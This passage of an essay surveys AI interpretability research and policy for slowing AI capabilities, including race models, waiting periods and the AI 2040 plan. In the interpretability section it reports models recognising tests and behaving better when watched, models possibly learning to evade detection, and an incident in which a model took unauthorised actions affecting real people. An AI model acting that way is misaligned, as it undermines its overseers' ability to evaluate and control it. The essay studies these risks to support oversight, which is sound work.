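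Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, if one counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata stresses that they depend on how many weak responses one counts and what one regards as a single job.

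A follow-up by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested a related model more directly. Switching off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron outputs raised the model's error measure for text prediction by only 2.9 per cent. AI research agents then wrote short descriptions of what neurons do. Given only a description, a second AI could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since random text would seldom contain what a particular neuron responds to, such as a mention of the Titanic.

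Anthropic's November study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), addressed a narrower question. Shone and Dunlap examined what a neuron adds to a model's output, as well as what makes it fire. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. The same neuron can still serve unrelated purposes at different times. One in a small Llama model adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The 1 per cent figure therefore doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90 per cent, though both make neurons look more readable than most researchers had thought.

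Understanding the parts of a model may not be enough to understand the whole. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that a strong connection between two readable parts can do nothing useful, and so suggest a role the parts don't play. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, cites several sceptics, including Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models, and Chris Potts of Stanford, who called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch.

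*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026), calls for testing interpretability methods on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns new to the model. This seems right for safety, because a model is most likely to behave in ways its developers don't expect when a situation is unlike its training. Evidence that most neurons have one function on ordinary text is of little use in estimating the chance of finding a harmful aim.

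### Can the tools find dangerous behaviour?

Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), found that examining neurons helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. Neurons were also better than keyword searches at detecting harmful text, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also examined models whose developers had tried to make them forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and a developer who looked only at the models' answers could easily miss this.

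Anthropic already uses interpretability in its safety assessments. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment score of 0 per cent, but the score rose to 8 per cent when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that turns a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. Researchers used it on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and found that its internal activity sometimes represented the situation as a possible test when its output did not mention one.

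Interpretability researchers also help investigate incidents, such as the one in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In that incident, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs. Such investigations may explain why a model misbehaved, but they start after the damage, whereas Amodei wanted a scan that would find problems beforehand.

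The best summary of what all this evidence can rule out is probably METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely in the company's models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had only Anthropic's internal report to go on, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing.

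If METR is right, it matters a great deal whether we understand AI systems before they become much more capable. The main reason for thinking today's models are safe is that their capabilities are limited, and that reason will disappear as they improve. We will need another reason by then, and interpretability isn't yet reliable enough to provide one alone.

### Are partial tools good enough?

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability might never reliably rule out deception by an AI model. Researchers can find signs that a model is deceiving them, but it is much harder to show that it isn't, because their tools explain only part of what happens inside the model and could miss the part that matters. In a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda explained that his team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer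 whole models and now favoured work it could test on current ones. One of his examples was work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a simple method had worked better than complicated ones.

Anthropic's interpretability team has similarly shifted its focus to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that developers may soon learn less from a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

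Imperfect tests can be enough when combined. In the earlier example, a scan that caught half of the harmful models left a 5.5 per cent chance that a model that passed was harmful. Suppose a company adds two more tests that also catch half, and the three make independent mistakes. A model that passes all three then has only a 1.6 per cent chance of being harmful, which is below the company's 2 per cent limit. But if all three miss the same models, the second and third tests add nothing.

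Interpretability is useful here partly because it can fail in different ways from other tests. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test will pass any test of behaviour, but researchers may be able to detect that recognition in the model's internal activity. This advantage would shrink if a more capable model learned to disguise that activity too.

Amodei's 2027 target now looks hard to meet, given METR's assessment with little more than a year to go. But partial understanding would also be useful. A developer who can't fully interpret a model might still learn to detect reliably whether it recognizes that it is being tested, and gaining that ability in time would make every other test more informative.

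### Does interpretability also speed up capability?

Understanding how a model works could help people build a better one, a case of technology coupling like that between brain emulation and neuromorphic AI. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* method, published in February 2026, provides some evidence of this. It uses interpretability to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. The method combines probes, which read a model's internal activity, with training by reward, as Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath explained on The Cognitive Revolution podcast (*Don't Fight Backprop*, 2026).

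Commercial use of interpretability could have a larger effect. Amodei noted that some laws require lenders to explain their mortgage decisions, which rules out models that nobody can explain. He wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage in such industries. If that works, some of the extra revenue will presumably pay for more capable models.

Advances in AI capabilities can also make systems easier to understand. Engineers adopted the architectural changes in Cammarata's image model to help deep networks learn, and those changes happened to make its neurons easier to interpret. More capable AI agents can also do interpretability research, as they did for Tigges and colleagues.

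Nobody seems to have measured how much interpretability has sped up capability gains overall. METR's explanation for the recent acceleration, that AI is doing more of the research, doesn't obviously involve interpretability.

By a rough calculation, a research programme that brings interpretability forward by a year does more good than harm unless it also brings capability forward by more than about four months. Suppose capability is expected to reach its threshold four years before interpretability does, with a standard deviation of three years for the gap, and that having interpretability first would cut the total risk by 8 percentage points. If the programme brings capability forward by only a month, it raises the chance that interpretability comes first from about 9 to 15 per cent, which removes about 0.5 points of risk. Losing that month of alignment research adds less than 0.1 points,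 on McAleese's guess that each lost year adds one point.

Work that only examines models probably stays well within that limit. Training on what the tools detect is more worrying, because it can make models more capable and teach them to evade detection. Goodfire's researchers discussed this danger on the podcast, and Amodei gives it as his reason for being very hesitant to train production models this way.

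## Can anyone change the order?

Knowing the value of bringing a technology forward by a year is of little use if nobody can do it. Some people think nobody can, because they believe inventions arrive once the knowledge and the demand for them exist, and that no person, company or government makes much difference to the date.

### The case for inevitability

Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" seems to support this view. The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg gives the example of Leonardo da Vinci, who imagined flight by airscrew a few centuries before anyone flew a helicopter.

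One reason to believe the conjecture is that a single developer can release a technology. Suppose releasing it would be a mistake, and each of 20 laboratories has an independent 5 per cent chance of misjudging this and releasing it. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Sandberg calls this the unilateralist's curse.

Inventors also duplicate one another's work. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. If Bell had never lived, people would probably have had telephones at about the same time.

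In 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, applied this reasoning to AI in an essay called *The Future of AI Is Already Written*. They pointed to simultaneous inventions, and to societies that developed similar technologies without any contact. They concluded that physical possibility and economic incentives largely fix the course of technology, so AI will automate the economy whatever anyone prefers, and people can choose only whether to hurry it along. (Their company would profit from hurrying.)

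This is a reasonable argument against expecting people to give up a valuable technology forever, but a much weaker argument against trying to change the order in which technologies arrive. The completion conjecture doesn't specify that order, so Bostrom could hold it and still want to change the order. The conjecture also assumes that research continues, but research would stop if a virus killed everyone before the vaccines were ready.

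Some orders are fixed because one technology depends on another. Telescopes need clear glass, and telegraphs need electricity. These two dependencies leave six of the 24 possible sequences of the four inventions, including some with the telegraph before the telescope. Sandberg thinks many technologies develop slowly and independently, which leaves their order highly contingent. Neither superintelligence nor nanotechnology obviously requires the other.

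Simultaneous discovery is also a bigger obstacle to delaying a technology than to speeding it up. If a second inventor is a year behind the first, stopping the first delays the technology by only a year. But if a funder helps the first inventor finish five years sooner, the technology arrives five years sooner, however many rivals there are.

### Inventions that came late

Many inventions seem to have arrived long after they became feasible. If so, people could have brought them forward without first bringing forward whatever they depended on. People flew small paper lanterns on hot air before AD 200, but nobody flew in a balloon until 1783. Wheeled luggage dates from the 1970s. Sandberg calls such inventions "sleeping beauties" and gives the example of the semaphore, which sends messages over long distances by visible signals. Babbage conceived his mechanical calculator in the 1820s and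 engineers had built most of it by 1991, but the machine tools of his own day were probably precise enough to make it.

Some of these delays have plausible explanations. A suitcase with wheels is more useful in a large airport than on a cobbled street. Toymakers in the ancient Americas put wheels on small animal figures, but a full-sized cart is much less useful without a horse or an ox to pull it. Even so, the lack of something essential probably doesn't explain every late invention.

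In all the examples, few people were trying very hard. This is encouraging for protective technologies that nobody can sell at a profit, because a modest effort might bring them forward by years. It is much less relevant to superintelligence, which some of the world's richest companies are racing to build.

Sandberg also imagines a better order, in which vaccines came before long sea voyages. He sees no strong reason why this couldn't have happened, and thinks it would have prevented the massive epidemics that followed Europeans' arrival in the Americas. But a protective technology also has to reach the people who need it. People in China were inoculating against smallpox by 1549, and perhaps centuries earlier, but this didn't protect people in Mexico.

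### Bans only have to last long enough

Slowing down the dangerous technology would also change the order, but bans have a mixed record. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for the ban. In the 1990s, the US government tried to stop advanced encryption from spreading abroad and mostly failed, because the code was easy to copy. A 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons, adopted before any army had used them on the battlefield, did better, and interest in the weapons still appears low. Bans on human cloning have also held, but Sandberg thinks this is simply because hardly anyone wants to clone people.

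Sandberg concludes from cases like these that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single body makes and enforces the decision. None of the bans he reviewed was watertight.

A ban that somebody eventually breaks can still change the order of arrival. If a treaty delays a weapon by ten years and the defence against it takes eight to develop, the defence arrives first.

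AI meets only some of Sandberg's conditions. Developers train the most capable models in huge data centres, which inspectors could find. But demand is enormous, companies in several countries are competing, and anyone can copy a finished model once it has been published or stolen. A ban on training new models therefore looks easier to enforce than a ban on using existing ones.

### Speeding up the protective technology

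Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, list three kinds of protective technology that people could speed up:

- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology so that it does less harm. An example is the code lock that prevents unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon.
- Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing the dangerous technology itself, as vaccines do for engineered viruses.
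- Substitute technologies provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

Inventing such a technology may not be enough. The United States began fitting code locks to nuclear weapons in the 1960s, but according to Sandberg the military resented them, took many years to use them properly, and may have set the codes to all zeros.

The approach requires that people can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives relative to others. Sandbrink et al. conclude that both are sometimes possible. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, adds that the approach can't replace broader oversight of innovation.

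Well-informed people often disagree about which technologies are protective, but Sandberg thinks foresight is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. For example, nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones that people could tell how destructive a nuclear bomb would be long before anyone built one. By contrast, Soviet censors in the 1960s let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, because they saw no military use for it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design a stealth bomber.

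The main evidence that people can change relative timing comes from low-emission energy. Sandberg reports that the price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped has doubled. Ten doublings therefore cut the price by 89 per cent. The early doublings are cheap because they require few modules, yet going from 10 to 20 megawatts lowers the price by the same proportion as going from 10,000 to 20,000. A government that pays for the first few doublings can make solar power attractive to ordinary customers, who then pay for the rest.

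These figures don't show how much of the fall in prices was due to subsidies. Larger sales lower prices, but lower prices also raise sales, and some of the progress would have happened anyway. Solar power also arrived long after coal, whose harm accumulates, so it shows that people can shorten the delay before protection arrives, but not that they can get protection in place first. Post-quantum cryptography is closer to that second case because the replacement already exists.

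Governments have produced larger accelerations. Sandberg thinks the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme brought the atomic bomb and the Moon landing forward by at least a decade. But each took a noticeable fraction of a superpower's budget, and the motive was an arms race. A protective technology would rarely attract that much money.

The unilateralist's curse gives safety funders an advantage. If a protective project is worthwhile but each of 20 funders has only a 10 per cent chance of recognising this, there is about an 88 per cent chance that at least one will fund it.

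### When a temporary push has a lasting effect

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, models how policy can redirect research. Scientists in the model improve either clean or dirty technology, depending on which would earn them more. New work builds on old, so if dirty technology starts far enough ahead, it attracts the research and its lead grows. A tax on pollution and a subsidy for clean research can reverse this. If the two technologies are close enough substitutes, these policies can be temporary, because scientists will prefer to work on clean technology once it has overtaken dirty technology.

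A simplified version with invented figures shows why starting early helps. Suppose dirty technology has a productivity of 4 and clean technology 2, research raises productivity by 10 per cent a year, and the profit from research is proportional to the productivity it builds on. A subsidy that slightly more than doubles the profit from clean research will attract the scientists, and clean technology will catch up in just over seven years. If the government waits ten years, dirty technology will have reached 10.4. The subsidy then has to multiply the profit from clean research by more than five and last about 17 years.

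The model is less encouraging about AI safety. Solar power can replace coal, but a customer who wants AI to write software can't buy safety research instead. Safety research may therefore never become more profitable than research on AI capabilities, and somebody would have to keep paying for it. If customers refused to buy capable AI unless it was also safe, profit would draw researchers towards whichever was lagging, capabilities or safety. But customers would bear only part of the harm from unsafe AI.

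### What happens if only the leader slows down?

A government that delays its own AI companies also has to consider its rivals. In Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower makes progress through its own research and by learning from the leader. If the leader stops and the follower continues, the follower catches up after

T* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months. Here G is the gap in capability when the leader stops, a is the follower's monthly progress from its own research, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader.

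Suppose the leader has stopped, and each month the follower closes 3.4 per cent of the original gap through its own research and 13.3 per cent of the remaining gap by learning from the leader. Catching up takes 12 months, because the follower has less left to learn as the gap shrinks. A follower that started at the same speed but relied entirely on its own research would keep that speed and catch up in six months.

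The leader in this example can pause for 12 months without losing its lead. Gan started from that figure, which the AI Futures Project had suggested along with a lead of four to eight months, and chose the other figures to fit.

Gan then simulated several ways for the leader to slow down while the follower races on. These are the chances of a global catastrophe:

| What the leader does | Total risk | Part that comes from the follower |
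|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 13% |
| Pauses for 12 months at the start and works on safety | 29% | 10% |
| Develops slowly throughout and spends more on safety | 41% | 31% |
| Does its research with models some months old | 87% | 36% |
| Slows down whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 47% |

When Gan leaves the follower out of the model, the last two policies make the leader's AI safer. With the follower included, they raise the risk to the world. They slow the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most capable and each month is most dangerous. The follower then catches up, so the world has two very dangerous projects instead of one. An early pause works better, as it did in Gan's model of a single company, because the leader's AI is still fairly weak at that point.

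The total risks depend heavily on an assumption that all danger ends when either country reaches the most advanced AI in the model. If the follower's project stays dangerous until it also reaches that level, racing carries a 99 per cent risk and even the 12-month pause carries 94 per cent. In that case, the leader's restraint reduces the risk only slightly unless the follower also becomes safer.

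Slowing the follower gives the leader more time. Halving the rate at which it learns from the leader, through better security for example, adds about three months to its catch-up time. If the leader uses the extra time to lengthen its pause, the total risk falls from 29 to 18 per cent. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for restrictions on computer chips, adds 1.3 months and lowers the risk to 24 per cent.

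### A speed limit that follows the evidence

A regulator also has to decide how much to slow a firm down without knowing how dangerous its technology is. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down. People learn whether the technology is harmful both by using more of it and by waiting. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it is more eager to scale up, either because it bears less of the harm or gets more of the gains.

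Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps the scale of the technology at each date and changes as the regulator learns more. To set the cap, the regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge, using only what it knows. The firm can go slower but not faster.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a technology is harmful. Full use is worth 10 if it is safe and −50 if it is harmful, an average of −2, so the regulator allows only a small trial. If a harmful technology would cause visible problems in half of such trials, a trial without problems lowers the chance that the technology is harmful to about 11 per cent. Full use is then worth 3.3 on average, and the regulator can raise the cap.

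The regulator in this example doesn't have to forecast when a dangerous capability will arrive, but it does have to judge how likely and severe the harm is and how quickly evidence will appear. It can revise those judgements as it goes.

Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that no other rule guarantees society a better outcome in the worst case, when the regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants. If the firm has no private information, the regulator can't improve on the path it would have chosen itself. If the firm knows more and chooses to go slower, society benefits, because a firm that is too keen to press ahead would slow down only for a good reason.

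They also found that, if the technology can have only a finite number of scales, this is the only rule that both provides that guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it later. This makes the limit more credible, since the firm can't hope that the regulator will abandon it. Both results still hold if waiting also gives people time to develop protection, such as vaccines or AI safety research.

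But the model has one firm and a regulator that can enforce its cap. If a foreign rival isn't subject to the cap, Gan's problem returns, and the speed that would be best without rivals may be too slow to keep the lead.

### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei has proposed a simpler speed limit. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for US legislation, including a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much stronger new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

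The purpose is to prevent AI from building its own successors faster than people can keep track. Every American company at the frontier would have to comply, and somebody would have to check which models each company's researchers were using. Amodei also wants independent evaluators inside the companies, with roughly the access of an employee, and they could presumably do the checking.

The wait would be most useful if safety researchers could work with the new model in the meantime. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Anthropic's own version, which restricts only research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. Safety researchers could therefore start using a new model before capability researchers do, which would speed up safety research relative to capability research as well as delay capability. This advantage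 depends on telling the two kinds of research apart, and companies would have an incentive to describe capability research as safety research.

Anthropic's wait is 14 days, much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for the law. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

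Two groups used models from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much time these measures would gain. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated the delay to two milestones on the way to superintelligence. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the delay to superintelligence itself.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
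|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

Lifland estimated that the six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low.

The gains are small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If a new model makes research 10 per cent faster, waiting 60 days for it sets research back by about five and a half days. If it doubles the speed of research, the same wait sets research back by 30 days. The rule therefore has the most effect when AI is speeding up research the most, which is when Amodei wants it.

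Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock point out that his current proposals wouldn't gain that much time. Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. Even if a company went through six generations of models on the way to dangerous AI, six waits would total only 84 days. He compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down a little when he ought to stop the car.

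Lifland is more positive. He supports the waiting period but wants it to be longer, and thinks even the 14-day version is useful practice. However, he expects making superintelligence safe to take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed, but considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

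Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

A waiting period makes researchers use older models. In Gan's simulation, this raised the total risk from 80 to 87 per cent when a foreign rival kept racing. A 60-day wait would presumably use up less of the lead over the rival than a longer lag, and Amodei also wants to keep export controls on chips, which slow the rival. But the simulation is still a reason to combine a domestic wait with measures that affect other countries.

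### Delaying superintelligence until 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A, which includes other countries from the start, as a recommendation, not a prediction. It describes a world where superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. AI continues to improve until 2035, when it reaches the level of top human experts, and development then pauses for five years.

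*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* contrasts the plan with a complete and permanent pause. Under Plan A, research on aligning and controlling AI continues. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode about the plan, describe a cautious decade in which people solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible.

This plan depends on much more than Amodei's proposal does. The United States and China would have to declare their computing power, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and train models only at sites the inspectors had checked. Other major powers would need to join, and companies would have to reveal their research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls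 this openness the main way the countries would decide what to regulate.

However, openness might backfire. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that trade safety for speed. In the model, states compete less when they learn that one is far ahead, but cut safety drastically to win when they learn they are nearly level. Public information makes the race less risky overall, except when a small lead is very likely to bring victory. Superintelligence may be such a case, so openness without an enforceable limit could make the race more dangerous.

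In Gan's model, if both countries pause for 24 months and work on safety, the risk falls from 80 to 7 per cent, again assuming that the danger ends when the first country finishes. But the pause might not last, because computing power keeps growing in the meantime. A country that cheats later can therefore advance faster, which leaves inspectors less time to detect it. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, compared with 8.6 months if it resumed after one year and 5.7 months after two.

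In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a race is worth 1, and cheating without being caught in time is worth 3.2. If q is the chance that inspectors catch a cheat in time, cheating doesn't pay as long as

3.2(1 − q) + 1q ≤ 2.5,

which means that q has to be at least 32 per cent. As the time available shrinks, the countries have to spend more on inspections to keep q that high. After about 19 months, the inspections would cost more than the agreement is worth to them. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement could last nearly 32 months, and if they cost twice as much, it couldn't start.

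Gan invented these values, so the 19 months isn't a forecast for Plan A, but it is far less than five years. The agreement lasts longer if inspections are cheap, countries can respond quickly, or computing power grows slowly. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research also makes restraint more valuable, which extends the agreement from about 19 to 25.5 months in Gan's example.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would monitor all use of computing power but gives no procedures for making decisions. The plan's appendix on possible failures includes cases where the monitoring works but regulators defer to the companies, or officials approve a system because they underestimate its risks. The limits on computing power would also be much less effective if a small laboratory found a way to build superintelligence without a large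 data centre.

Kokotajlo and Lifland know that their plan faces difficult politics, with a gridlocked Congress and tension between the United States and China. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right policy to people who probably won't listen. If China refused any deal and seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down to gain more time.
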